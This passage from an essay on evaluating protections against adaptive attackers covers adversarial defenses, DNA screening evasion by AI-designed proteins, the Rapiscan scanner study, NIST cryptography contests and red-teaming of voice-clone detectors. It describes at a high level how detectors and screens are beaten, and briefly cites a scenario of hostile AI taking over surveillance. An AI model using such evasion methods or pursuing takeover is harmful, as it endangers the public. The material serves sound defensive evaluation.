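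Fixed tests are still worth running first, because a failure is evidence that a protection is unsound. In the example, only one of the 17 protections that fail the fixed test is sound, so failing lowers the probability that a protection is sound from 0.20 to 0.06.

The table also shows how much depends on the starting belief. Someone who already has good reason to think a protection works, perhaps because its mechanism is simple and well understood, can keep trusting it after a fixed test, but the trust comes from that earlier reason rather than from the test.

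### Less harm may be enough

Many people would object that the example treats a protection as either sound or unsound. A classifier defense counts as broken if an attacker can reliably defeat it, but a society-wide protection helps if it reduces harm below what society would otherwise suffer, even if it sometimes fails. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation in those terms.

The objection is a good one, and a small calculation shows how much of it holds. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a protection faces 1,000 attempted attacks a year, 900 by people who use standard methods and 100 by people who adapt to it. It stops 95% of the standard attempts but only 10% of the adapted ones. One unit of harm is the damage done by one successful standard attack.

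| Assumption | Harm without the protection | Harm with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every successful attack does equal damage | 1,000 | 135 | 87% |
| The same, but half of the standard attackers learn to adapt | 1,000 | 518 | 48% |
| Nobody learns, but an adapted attack does 100 times the damage | 10,900 | 9,045 | 17% |

In the first row, a protection that any researcher would call broken prevents most of the harm. Spam is roughly like this, since a filter can be well worth having even though skilled spammers get past it. In the last row, the same protection stops just as many attacks but does little good, because the few attackers it misses cause nearly all the harm. Engineered pandemics and attacks on power grids may be closer to the last row.

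So the objection does show that a protection can be useful even if an attacker could beat it. But it doesn't justify relying on a fixed test, which measures only the 95%. The reduction in harm also depends on the 10%, on how many attackers adapt, and on how much damage they do. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recommends that testers replace fixed test sets with ongoing evaluations that add up the harm under adaptive attackers over time. That total would be much closer to what a government needs to know.

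### Defenders also get another move

The standard game over image classifiers ends once the attacker has broken the defense, but real defenders can respond. Dai and colleagues turned their call for quick updates into a definition. They call a defense resilient if it meets four conditions when attackers come up with a new kind of attack:

- Its error rate on known attacks stays below a limit, δₖ.
- Its error rate with the new attack included stays below a looser limit, δᵤ, even before any update.
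- Within a short time Δt, an update brings that error rate down to δₖ as well.
- It stays accurate on inputs that nobody has altered.

What matters under this definition is how long the defender takes to recover. If a new kind of attack appears every T days, the defense spends a fraction Δt/T of its time in the weaker state. With a new attack every 90 days and nine days for an update, that is 10% of the time. If AI helps attackers find a new one every ten days, it becomes 90%, and the defenders have to get their updates down to one day to return to 10%. (These numbers are invented as well.)

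Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to do automatically. The defender sees only the altered input, without the original or the correct label. An attacker who knows that the defense learns from its inputs can poison it by feeding it misleading ones. A model trained to resist a new attack may lose its resistance to an old one. Current training methods also need many examples of an attack, while a quick recovery has to work with only a few. Dai and colleagues suggest starting with an easier version of the problem, in which the defender finds out how the new attack works, for instance from a published paper. In 2024 they knew of no work that addressed even this version directly.

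Other researchers tried defenses that adjust to each input as it arrives. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-examined nine of them. Some clean the picture before it reaches the classifier, and others adjust the classifier's parameters or internal values. The table shows results for five of the nine on CIFAR-10, with each pixel changed by up to 8/255.

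| Designers | Reported robust accuracy | Re-measured | Same model without the defense | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| Hwang and colleagues | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Yoon and colleagues | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |
| Shi and colleagues | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |

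All nine papers had overstated their defense's robustness, and none of the defenses was significantly better than a good static model. Four of the defenses made a robust model weaker. The defense by Yoon's team added some robustness to an undefended classifier, but adversarial training adds more and does not slow the classifier down once it is trained.

Kang's result shows how easily such a test goes wrong. The designers ran AutoAttack on the underlying model and tried the resulting pictures on the defended one. AutoAttack returns the original picture when it fails to find an adversarial example, and the underlying model was already fairly robust, so most of the pictures were unaltered. The defended model had 60.9% robust accuracy on 1,000 pictures in this test, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues used an attack that altered every picture.

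These failures are weaker evidence against the objection than they seem. Each of the nine defenses follows a fixed procedure that an attacker can study in advance, and none of them uses information from earlier attacks. A security team, by contrast, can investigate a break-in and fix the flaw that allowed it. The 2022 results are a reason to be wary of products that promise to adapt automatically, but they don't show how well people can repair a protection between attacks.

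People can repair a protection only if they notice the attack and survive it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* lists delays in learning of successful attacks among the main barriers to adaptive defenses, along with false alarms and the risk that the adaptive component will introduce new weaknesses. A social media company can lose to a new kind of fake account every month and catch up each time. But Bernardi and colleagues point out that some risks could cause permanent damage if left unchecked even briefly, in which case a fast update comes too late. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls incident response and resilience necessary, particularly where prevention is difficult, but grants that preparing for unforeseen incidents is hard.

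### Weak evidence, likely failure or futility

Wherever the four premises hold, a pass on a fixed test is weak evidence that a protection works. That is a modest conclusion, and it is easy to draw a more dramatic one by mistake.

A stronger conclusion, that the protection will probably fail, depends on how likely it seemed to fail before the test. In the invented example, 77% of the protections that pass the fixed test are unsound, but 80% of all the protections were unsound to begin with. The record of broken classifiers can justify such low initial confidence only for protections that resemble classifiers.

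Broken classifiers don't support the most extreme conclusion, that building society-wide protections is futile. Protections would be futile only if none of them reduced harm, or if a single failure undid all the rest. Adversarial training kept part of its strength for years, and most harms short of a takeover come in degrees, so partial protection can still reduce them. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a 2025 forum post, comes close to claiming that a single failure undoes everything. It argues that hostile AI can break the whole defensive framework by winning in any one domain that is enough for a takeover, and that defensive AI is at a disadvantage because it has to obey the law. Yet the post also proposes defenses for computer networks, biology and physical infrastructure.

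Carlini advised the alignment researchers to choose problems they could solve without first solving adversarial examples. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) likewise favors methods that still work when the models in them are vulnerable, partly because fewer people have tried this. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, applies a similar idea to society. According to *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, defenses should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting the wolves would require surveilling everyone, and he worries that a powerful AI could take over the surveillance system and use it to attack.

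If a protection has to tell attacks from harmless activity, an attacker can look for the cases it gets wrong, just as with a classifier. A protection that works whatever form the attack takes gives the attacker fewer such cases to look for. The four measures below differ in how much they depend on recognizing attacks.

| Measure | Has to recognize the attack | Is a fixed test weak evidence? | Would an adaptive attacker probably succeed? |
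|---|---|---|---|
| Content detector | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Screening list | Yes | Yes, for anything not on the list | Depends on the gaps in the list and the risk of getting caught |
| Offline backups | No | Only in part | Not at preventing recovery, if the backups are well kept |
| Indoor air filtration | No | Only in part | Not by altering the germ alone |

A content detector is a classifier, so the same argument applies to it. Anyone who can query it, or get hold of a similar one, can keep changing a fake picture until it passes. Carlini (2021), in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, showed why this matters with the example of Andrew Walz, a fictitious 2020 candidate for Congress whose account Twitter had verified. The example came from work with Hany Farid on evading detectors of AI-generated images, with and without access to the detector's inner workings. High accuracy on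 known fakes is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch next year's fakes. The detector may still be worth running, since it can catch people who don't try to evade it.

DNA suppliers that screen orders compare them with a list of known dangerous sequences. Testing the software with sequences from that list shows that it can find those sequences. It doesn't show whether the software would catch dangerous sequences missing from the list, and it doesn't cover suppliers that do not screen. So a fixed test is weak evidence here too. It is less clear whether the protection is likely to fail, because an attacker who has to place real orders under a real name cannot try a thousand variations. Checking customers therefore strengthens the screening, even though it does not improve the matching.

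**Offline backups** don't depend on spotting an attack. If criminals encrypt a hospital's files, the hospital can rebuild its systems from copies kept disconnected from the network, even if the criminals used a new program. A drill in which staff restore everything from the copies is a fixed test, but it provides real evidence because most of what it checks would be the same in an attack. An intruder can still corrupt the data for months before staff notice, until the bad data has reached every copy, or steal the files and threaten to publish them, which no backup prevents. A good drill would include slow corruption of the data.

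MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) makes a related case for old-fashioned security. Its author, who stopped the WannaCry worm that spread by itself through huge numbers of computers in 2017, contends that familiar defenses can stop even the fastest attacks without any AI. This claim covers only part of what an adaptive attacker might do, because an attack can be new without being fast.

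**Indoor air filtration** relies on physics in a similar way. Suppose a room's ventilation replaces all its air twice an hour, and a filter cleans four more roomfuls an hour. If the air mixes well, the concentration of germs falls to

$$\frac{2}{2+4} = \frac{1}{3}$$

of what it was. The same calculation applies to any germ that travels on particles the filter catches equally well, so a designer who alters its genes to evade a screening list or a vaccine gains nothing against the filter. A test with harmless particles of the same size is good evidence for this part of the claim.

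A particle test in one room is weaker evidence about how many infections the filter would prevent. In a common simple model, a person who breathes in a dose d becomes infected with probability 1 − e⁻ᵈ. Cutting the dose from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the risk from 26% to 10%, but if the dose falls from 30 to 10, nearly everyone still becomes infected. An attacker may also choose a building without filters or a germ that does not spread through the air, and the test cannot show how much harder either change would make the attack.

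## Testing a society-wide protection against an attacker who adapts

Few society-wide protections have been tested against an attacker who could adapt. One of the clearest cases comes from airport security, where researchers managed to buy the machine that attackers would have to get past.

### An airport scanner and two kinds of attacker

The Rapiscan Secure 1000 is a full-body scanner that uses reflected X-rays to make an image through a person's clothing. US airports used it from 2009 to 2013, as part of a scanner program that cost more than $1 billion. Mowery, Wustrow and colleagues (2014), in *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner*, tested an unused one they had bought on eBay from someone who got it at a government surplus auction. Theirs were the first experiments on such a scanner by anyone independent of the makers and buyers.

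The researchers compared two attackers. The naive attacker hides weapons as people did before the scanner existed. The adaptive attacker knows how the scanner works, can run test scans, and uses the images to improve the next attempt. The scanner did well against the naive attacker, since guns, knives and blocks of explosive on the front or back of the body showed up clearly. After practicing on the scanner, the researchers were able to hide a pistol, a knife, and more than 200 grams of simulated plastic explosive with a detonator.

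Sandia National Laboratories tested a prototype in 1991, apparently with only naive attackers in mind. In one of Sandia's images, a block of explosive is visible almost entirely because of a feature an attacker could remove. The detector that relied on the black borders of MNIST digits had the same fault.

The first attempts at a new hiding method often showed up on the scan, and the method became reliable only after repeated refinement. Keeping the design secret had achieved little, because outsiders had already worked out two of the successful methods from published material. Mowery and colleagues concluded that keeping the machine itself away from attackers might work better. That would also be difficult, since another unit stayed on sale on eBay for months and staff at every checkpoint have access to one.

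The study shows that an attacker could defeat the scanner, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen or how many weapons trained airport staff would miss. It presents only images and the researchers' judgments of them, and airports used newer versions of the machine. Some attacks failed. For example, the researchers could not take over the X-ray tube's control board from the operator's computer, which they attributed to the board's simple design. They suggested adding extra scans and a metal detector, which would stop some of the successful attacks, but the extra scans would nearly halve the number of passengers a checkpoint could handle and double each passenger's radiation dose.

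### DNA screening before and after a repair

DNA screening relies on a list of known dangerous sequences, but AI design tools can now rewrite a protein so that its sequence changes while its structure, and perhaps its function, stays much the same. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether screening software would still flag these proteins. They generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. They ran the experiment entirely on computers.

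*Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Khan and Thorat, 2026), a review of such tests, reports that every screening system in the test missed some of the variants. The team then spent ten months on a fix and distributed it to DNA companies around the world, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*.

Reports differ on how well the repair worked. Khan and Thorat say the repaired software flagged 97% of the variants. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* gives an average of 72%, with nearly all of the most hazardous designs caught. The 72% figure probably covers all the variants, and the 97% figure only those most likely to function like the original protein.

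Much the same team tested four of the repaired tools again in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), this time to see whether they would still recognize a redesigned sequence if someone ordered it in short pieces. They used 5,505 sequences of concern, mostly redesigned ones, and 1,036 harmless ones, and counted a sequence as flagged if the tool flagged at least one of its pieces. With pieces as short as roughly 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), two tools did about as well as on whole sequences. The third missed too many dangerous sequences and the fourth raised too many false alarms, though other versions from the same two suppliers did better.

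To combine misses and false alarms in one score, they used Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{tp \cdot tn - fp \cdot fn}{\sqrt{(tp+fp)(tp+fn)(tn+fp)(tn+fn)}}$$

Here tp and fn count the dangerous sequences that the tool catches and misses, and tn and fp count the harmless ones that it passes and wrongly flags. A perfect tool scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. At 50 nucleotides the tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8. On a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, a tool that got 75% of each right would score 0.5, and one that got 90% of each right would score 0.8.

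Wittmann and colleagues tested the repaired tools against a new fixed attack. They took the sequences from the earlier study and kept only those that at least three of the four tools had flagged when whole. Nobody searched for new designs that might get past the repaired tools. The test therefore showed that one particular trick does not undo the repair, which is weaker than their conclusion that the tools would probably flag even a determined adversary's orders.

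A laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may not be able to change a sequence enough to evade the repaired software and still produce a working protein. A test that counts only how many altered sequences get past the software can make screening look worse than it is, because a sequence that doesn't produce a working protein is not a successful attack.

### When a risk model treats the attacker like an earthquake

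Governments use risk assessments to decide which protections to buy, and an assessment with a poor model of the attacker can mislead them just as a fixed test can. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a computer model that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would release them. It used a tree of possible events, from the decision to attack to the resulting casualties. Experts assigned probabilities to these events, including the terrorists' choices, as they would for an earthquake or a reactor failure.

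DHS asked the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, to review the model. In 2008 the council's committee objected that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), five committee members illustrated the objection with the attacks of September 11, 2001. They wrote that experts using this kind of model would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda's choice of target and of weapon, and that multiplying these probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant.

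Multiplying small probabilities is not a mistake in itself, because many unlikely scenarios can add up to a large risk. The more serious fault is that the probabilities stay the same when the defenses change. Suppose that attacks A and B would each do 100 units of harm, and that experts think a terrorist would choose A 90% of the time. The defender can either spend the whole budget on A or share it between the two. (The figures are invented.)

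| Spending | Harm from A | Harm from B | Expected harm with fixed probabilities | Harm if the attacker picks the worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Everything on A | 10 | 100 | 19 | 100 |
| Shared | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If we assume the probabilities are fixed, spending everything on A seems to remove 81% of the harm. But an attacker who sees that spending and switches to B does as much harm as if the defender had spent nothing.

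The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the 2008 report, describes a model that reverses this order of reasoning. The defender chooses a set of defenses d, the attacker sees it and chooses attack a, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever response m those defenses allow:

$$\min_{d}\ \max_{a}\ \left[\mathrm{damage}(d,a) - \max_{m}\ \mathrm{mitigation}(d,a,m)\right]$$

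The committee called this a very conservative model for the defender, and it can overstate the danger. A real attacker may not have the skill for attack B, or may want something other than the most damage. But the model shows when a defense only moves the attack elsewhere.

The committee advised against using the 2006 assessment for any decision until DHS had corrected it. DHS replied that it would adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later editions. The committee also noted that TOPOFF 3, the most comprehensive terrorism response exercise the United States had held by then, used scripted attacks. It recommended red teams, but pointed out that a government that finds weaknesses still has to work out how to divide its money among defenses.

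### Competitions that invite attack

Cryptographers let anyone attack a proposal for years before people depend on it. In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for encryption and signature methods that would withstand quantum computers. Designers had to publish the full method with working code, state how much security they claimed, and discuss the known attacks. NIST received 82 submissions and accepted 69 as complete. Other researchers broke several within weeks, and designers soon withdrew five.

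Some weaknesses took much longer to find. Rainbow, a signature scheme, had reached the final group when Ward Beullens showed in early 2022 that a laptop could recover a secret key for its smallest version in about a weekend. In July 2022 NIST picked its first four methods and kept four others, including the encryption method SIKE, for further study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's designers had meant that version to be about as hard to break as a cipher with 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

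SIKE had a good record until then. Its underlying scheme dated from 2011, the designers had kept nothing secret, and Microsoft had offered $50,000 to anyone who broke a scaled-down version. The attack relied on a theorem Ernst Kani had published in 1997, in a branch of mathematics few cryptographers knew well.

Even so, survival in such a contest is worth far more than a pass on the designers' own tests. If researchers have a chance h of finding a hidden flaw in any one year, the flaw stays hidden for t years with probability

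$$u = (1-h)^t$$

If a flawed scheme has a 20% chance of being broken each year, it has only a 9% chance of lasting 11 years. If the yearly chance is 2%, perhaps because few people with the right knowledge are looking, it has an 80% chance of lasting that long. Survival is therefore evidence of security only to the extent that capable people spent those years attacking the scheme. Nobody can measure the yearly chance, h, directly, and the break of SIKE suggests that h was lower for that scheme than many had supposed.

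NIST also prepared in case an algorithm that had survived testing failed later. In 2025 it chose another encryption method, HQC, as a backup whose security depends on different mathematics from the main standard.

### A sound test, worked through

Most society-wide protections will never attract hundreds of cryptographers, but a smaller test can copy much of what makes the competitions informative. The testers need to specify the claim they are testing and the attacker it covers. They need to give the red team full details of the protection, feedback, and chances to retry. They also need to score the protection by the best attack found, report the budget with the result, and retest after every change.

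Suppose phone companies screen calls for AI-cloned voices because criminals use them to impersonate people's relatives and ask for money. When the software detects a clone, it warns the person who answered. The software's makers test it on 1,000 recordings from five well-known cloning programs. It flags 970, and they announce that it stops 97% of voice-cloning fraud.

Nobody can test that announcement, since it does not specify which criminals or how hard they try. Similarly, DNA screening is meant to rule out danger, but *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) says that in practice it can rule out only known dangerous sequences and close variants of them. Instead of their announcement, the phone companies might claim: "A criminal group with $150,000 and three months can get a convincing cloned voice through without a warning in at most 20% of calls, and at most one genuine call in 1,000 triggers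 a false warning."

The claim has to include the limit on false warnings, because software that warned about every call would catch every clone. In a country with 100 million calls a day, one false warning per 1,000 calls would mean 100,000 a day. The claim also has to include the word "convincing", because a voice too distorted to fool a relative does not defeat the software. Listeners who know the real speaker should therefore judge each clone.

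The testers must also state what the attacker can do. In this test, the group can buy cloning software, hire a speech engineer and open phone accounts, but it cannot bribe phone company staff. If bribery is a realistic risk, the companies need to test for it separately.

The red team then gets the software, its settings and a description of its training data. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle and saves money, because the team doesn't have to spend its three months working out what a criminal could learn in three years. Some of the team should work without this information, so that the companies find out how much protection they would lose if it leaked.

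The scanner study showed how much feedback and retries matter, so one group of testers gets a private copy of the software, which scores every recording. A second group can only place calls over the real network, where the companies block an account after a warning. Each group makes 200 final calls to measure its success.

Testers have to report the attackers' budget along with the result. Suppose the group with the private copy gets 6% of calls through after one week, 22% after four weeks and 41% after twelve. If it had stopped after a week, the companies would have announced that their claim had held up. Because the figure was still rising when the money ran out, 41% is a minimum for what a better-funded group could achieve.

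If criminals have a private copy, the protection should be scored against the best attack for each call, as with images. Without a copy, they have to commit to a method before calling, so the protection should be scored against the single method that works best overall. Luck can inflate this second score. If 20 methods each really work 10% of the time and the team tries each on 50 calls, there is a 70% chance that at least one will appear to work at least 18% of the time. The team should therefore pick its best method first and then measure it on new calls.

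After seeing the results, the makers update the software and replay the red team's old recordings. Only 5% now get through, but this is again a fixed test, like the retest of the DNA tools, so the red team needs time to attack the new version.

| Test | Calls that get through |
|---|---|
| Makers' recordings | 3% |
| Red team, real network only | 14% |
| Red team, private copy | 41% |
| Old attacks on the updated software | 5% |
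| Red team, private copy of the updated software | 27% |

The claim fails both before and after the update. A narrower claim still holds: criminals who cannot get a copy of the software will succeed in at most 20% of calls. The phone companies can rely on this only if copies are hard to get. If they install the software on every customer's handset, any criminal can buy a handset and practice on it, as Mowery and colleagues did with the scanner.

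A retest can also be necessary when the software has not changed, because new cloning programs appear and last year's result applies only to the attacks available then.

### One break refutes a claim, but a pass proves little

A single success refutes the claim that no attacker can get past a protection, but testing a claim about a rate takes more trials. The group with the private copy got 82 of its 200 calls through, far more than chance could explain if the true rate were 20%. The group on the real network got 28 through, so its true rate with that method is probably between 10% and just under 20%, which supports the narrower claim, but only by a small margin.

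A pass has a different weakness, which more trials do not cure. If an attack fails 300 times in a row, we can be 95% confident that it works less than 1% of the time, because an attack with a 1% success rate would fail that often with probability

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

A test covers only the attacks that the team tried. Even if all of them fail, an attack that the team hasn't thought of might still succeed. The encryption scheme SIKE withstood years of attacks before an idea from outside the usual literature broke it. Certified defenses avoid this problem because they come with a proof, but nobody knows how to write such a proof for a country's protections against phone fraud.

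Testers can also rarely check a whole society's protection at once. No government can release a dangerous germ to see how well its hospitals, laboratories and filters work together. Testers instead use harmless stand-ins or simulations, or try one part at a time. Khan and Thorat warn that these safer tests may miss critical problems, while more realistic ones may raise legal and ethical issues.

Testing the parts separately can miss the gaps between them. Some DNA companies do not screen orders at all, so an attacker could order from them even if the screening software were perfect. An experiment by Kevin Esvelt's team at MIT came closer to testing the whole system. With the FBI's knowledge, the team ordered DNA for the toxin ricin and the 1918 influenza virus, using several techniques to avoid detection. Most of the suppliers delivered, though the industry's association replied that the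 system had worked as intended.

That disagreement is hard to settle unless suppliers state exactly what they promise. Delivering to a real research team may not be a failure if they promise only to check that a customer looks legitimate, but it clearly is if they promise that nobody can obtain these sequences by disguising an order.

### Publishing a break

Defenders can use a good red-team report to decide what to repair, but attackers can also use it to decide what to try. The right way to publish one therefore depends on who relies on the protection and how quickly it can be fixed. Castryck and Decru could release their attack on SIKE at once because NIST had not standardized SIKE and hardly anyone depended on it.

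That was not true of DNA screening. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team treated the weakness as a zero-day, a flaw that defenders have had no time to fix, and held back publication until protections were in place. Researchers must request access to the sensitive data. Mowery and colleagues warned the scanner's maker and DHS before publishing and left out a few details. By then, US airports had removed the scanner for unrelated reasons, but some courthouses and prisons still used it.

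If testers withhold details, outsiders cannot check the result. A secret test might contain a mistake, like Carlini's faulty copy of stochastic activation pruning, that makes the defense look stronger or weaker than it is. One remedy is to let a second team, with no ties to the defense's makers, repeat the test under a confidentiality agreement. Mowery and colleagues note that evaluators hired by a manufacturer or its customers may have little incentive to find problems, and several of the people who tested the DNA tools worked for companies that make or use them.

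Makers of a protection may also prefer not to know its weaknesses. Khan and Thorat point out that companies that reveal weaknesses risk their reputation and may lose customers, and that there is no agreed standard for testing DNA screening or responding to the results. A government that wants honest tests may have to pay for them and protect firms that report what they find.

The best time to find a flaw is before anyone relies on the protection, when the testers can publish everything, the designers can start again, and nobody has yet spent $1 billion on machines.

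### What fixed tests are still good for

NIST's competition also used fixed tests. Every submission had to include known-answer tests, which list inputs with the outputs that correct code should produce. Passing them shows that a program follows the design, but nobody takes that as evidence that the design is secure.

Similarly, new members of the DNA companies' industry association must run a set of test sequences to show that their screening is reasonably accurate, according to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (2019). The article adds that it is hard to say when a screening system is "good enough", partly because each company keeps the details of its own system private. The test sequences can catch a badly installed system, which is a common and avoidable failure.

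Fixed tests are also useful for checking that something has stayed the same over time. Rerunning a red team's old attacks after every update, for example, makes it easy to detect a weakness that has returned. Fixed tests also allow a fair comparison between two products, if nobody has tuned either one to the test. Scripted exercises such as TOPOFF 3 can teach hospitals and police whom to call, even if a real attacker would not follow the script.

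Many attackers are naive, so it was useful to test the scanner with carelessly hidden weapons, which it did find. Anyone who quotes the result should say that it was measured "against people who do not change their methods".
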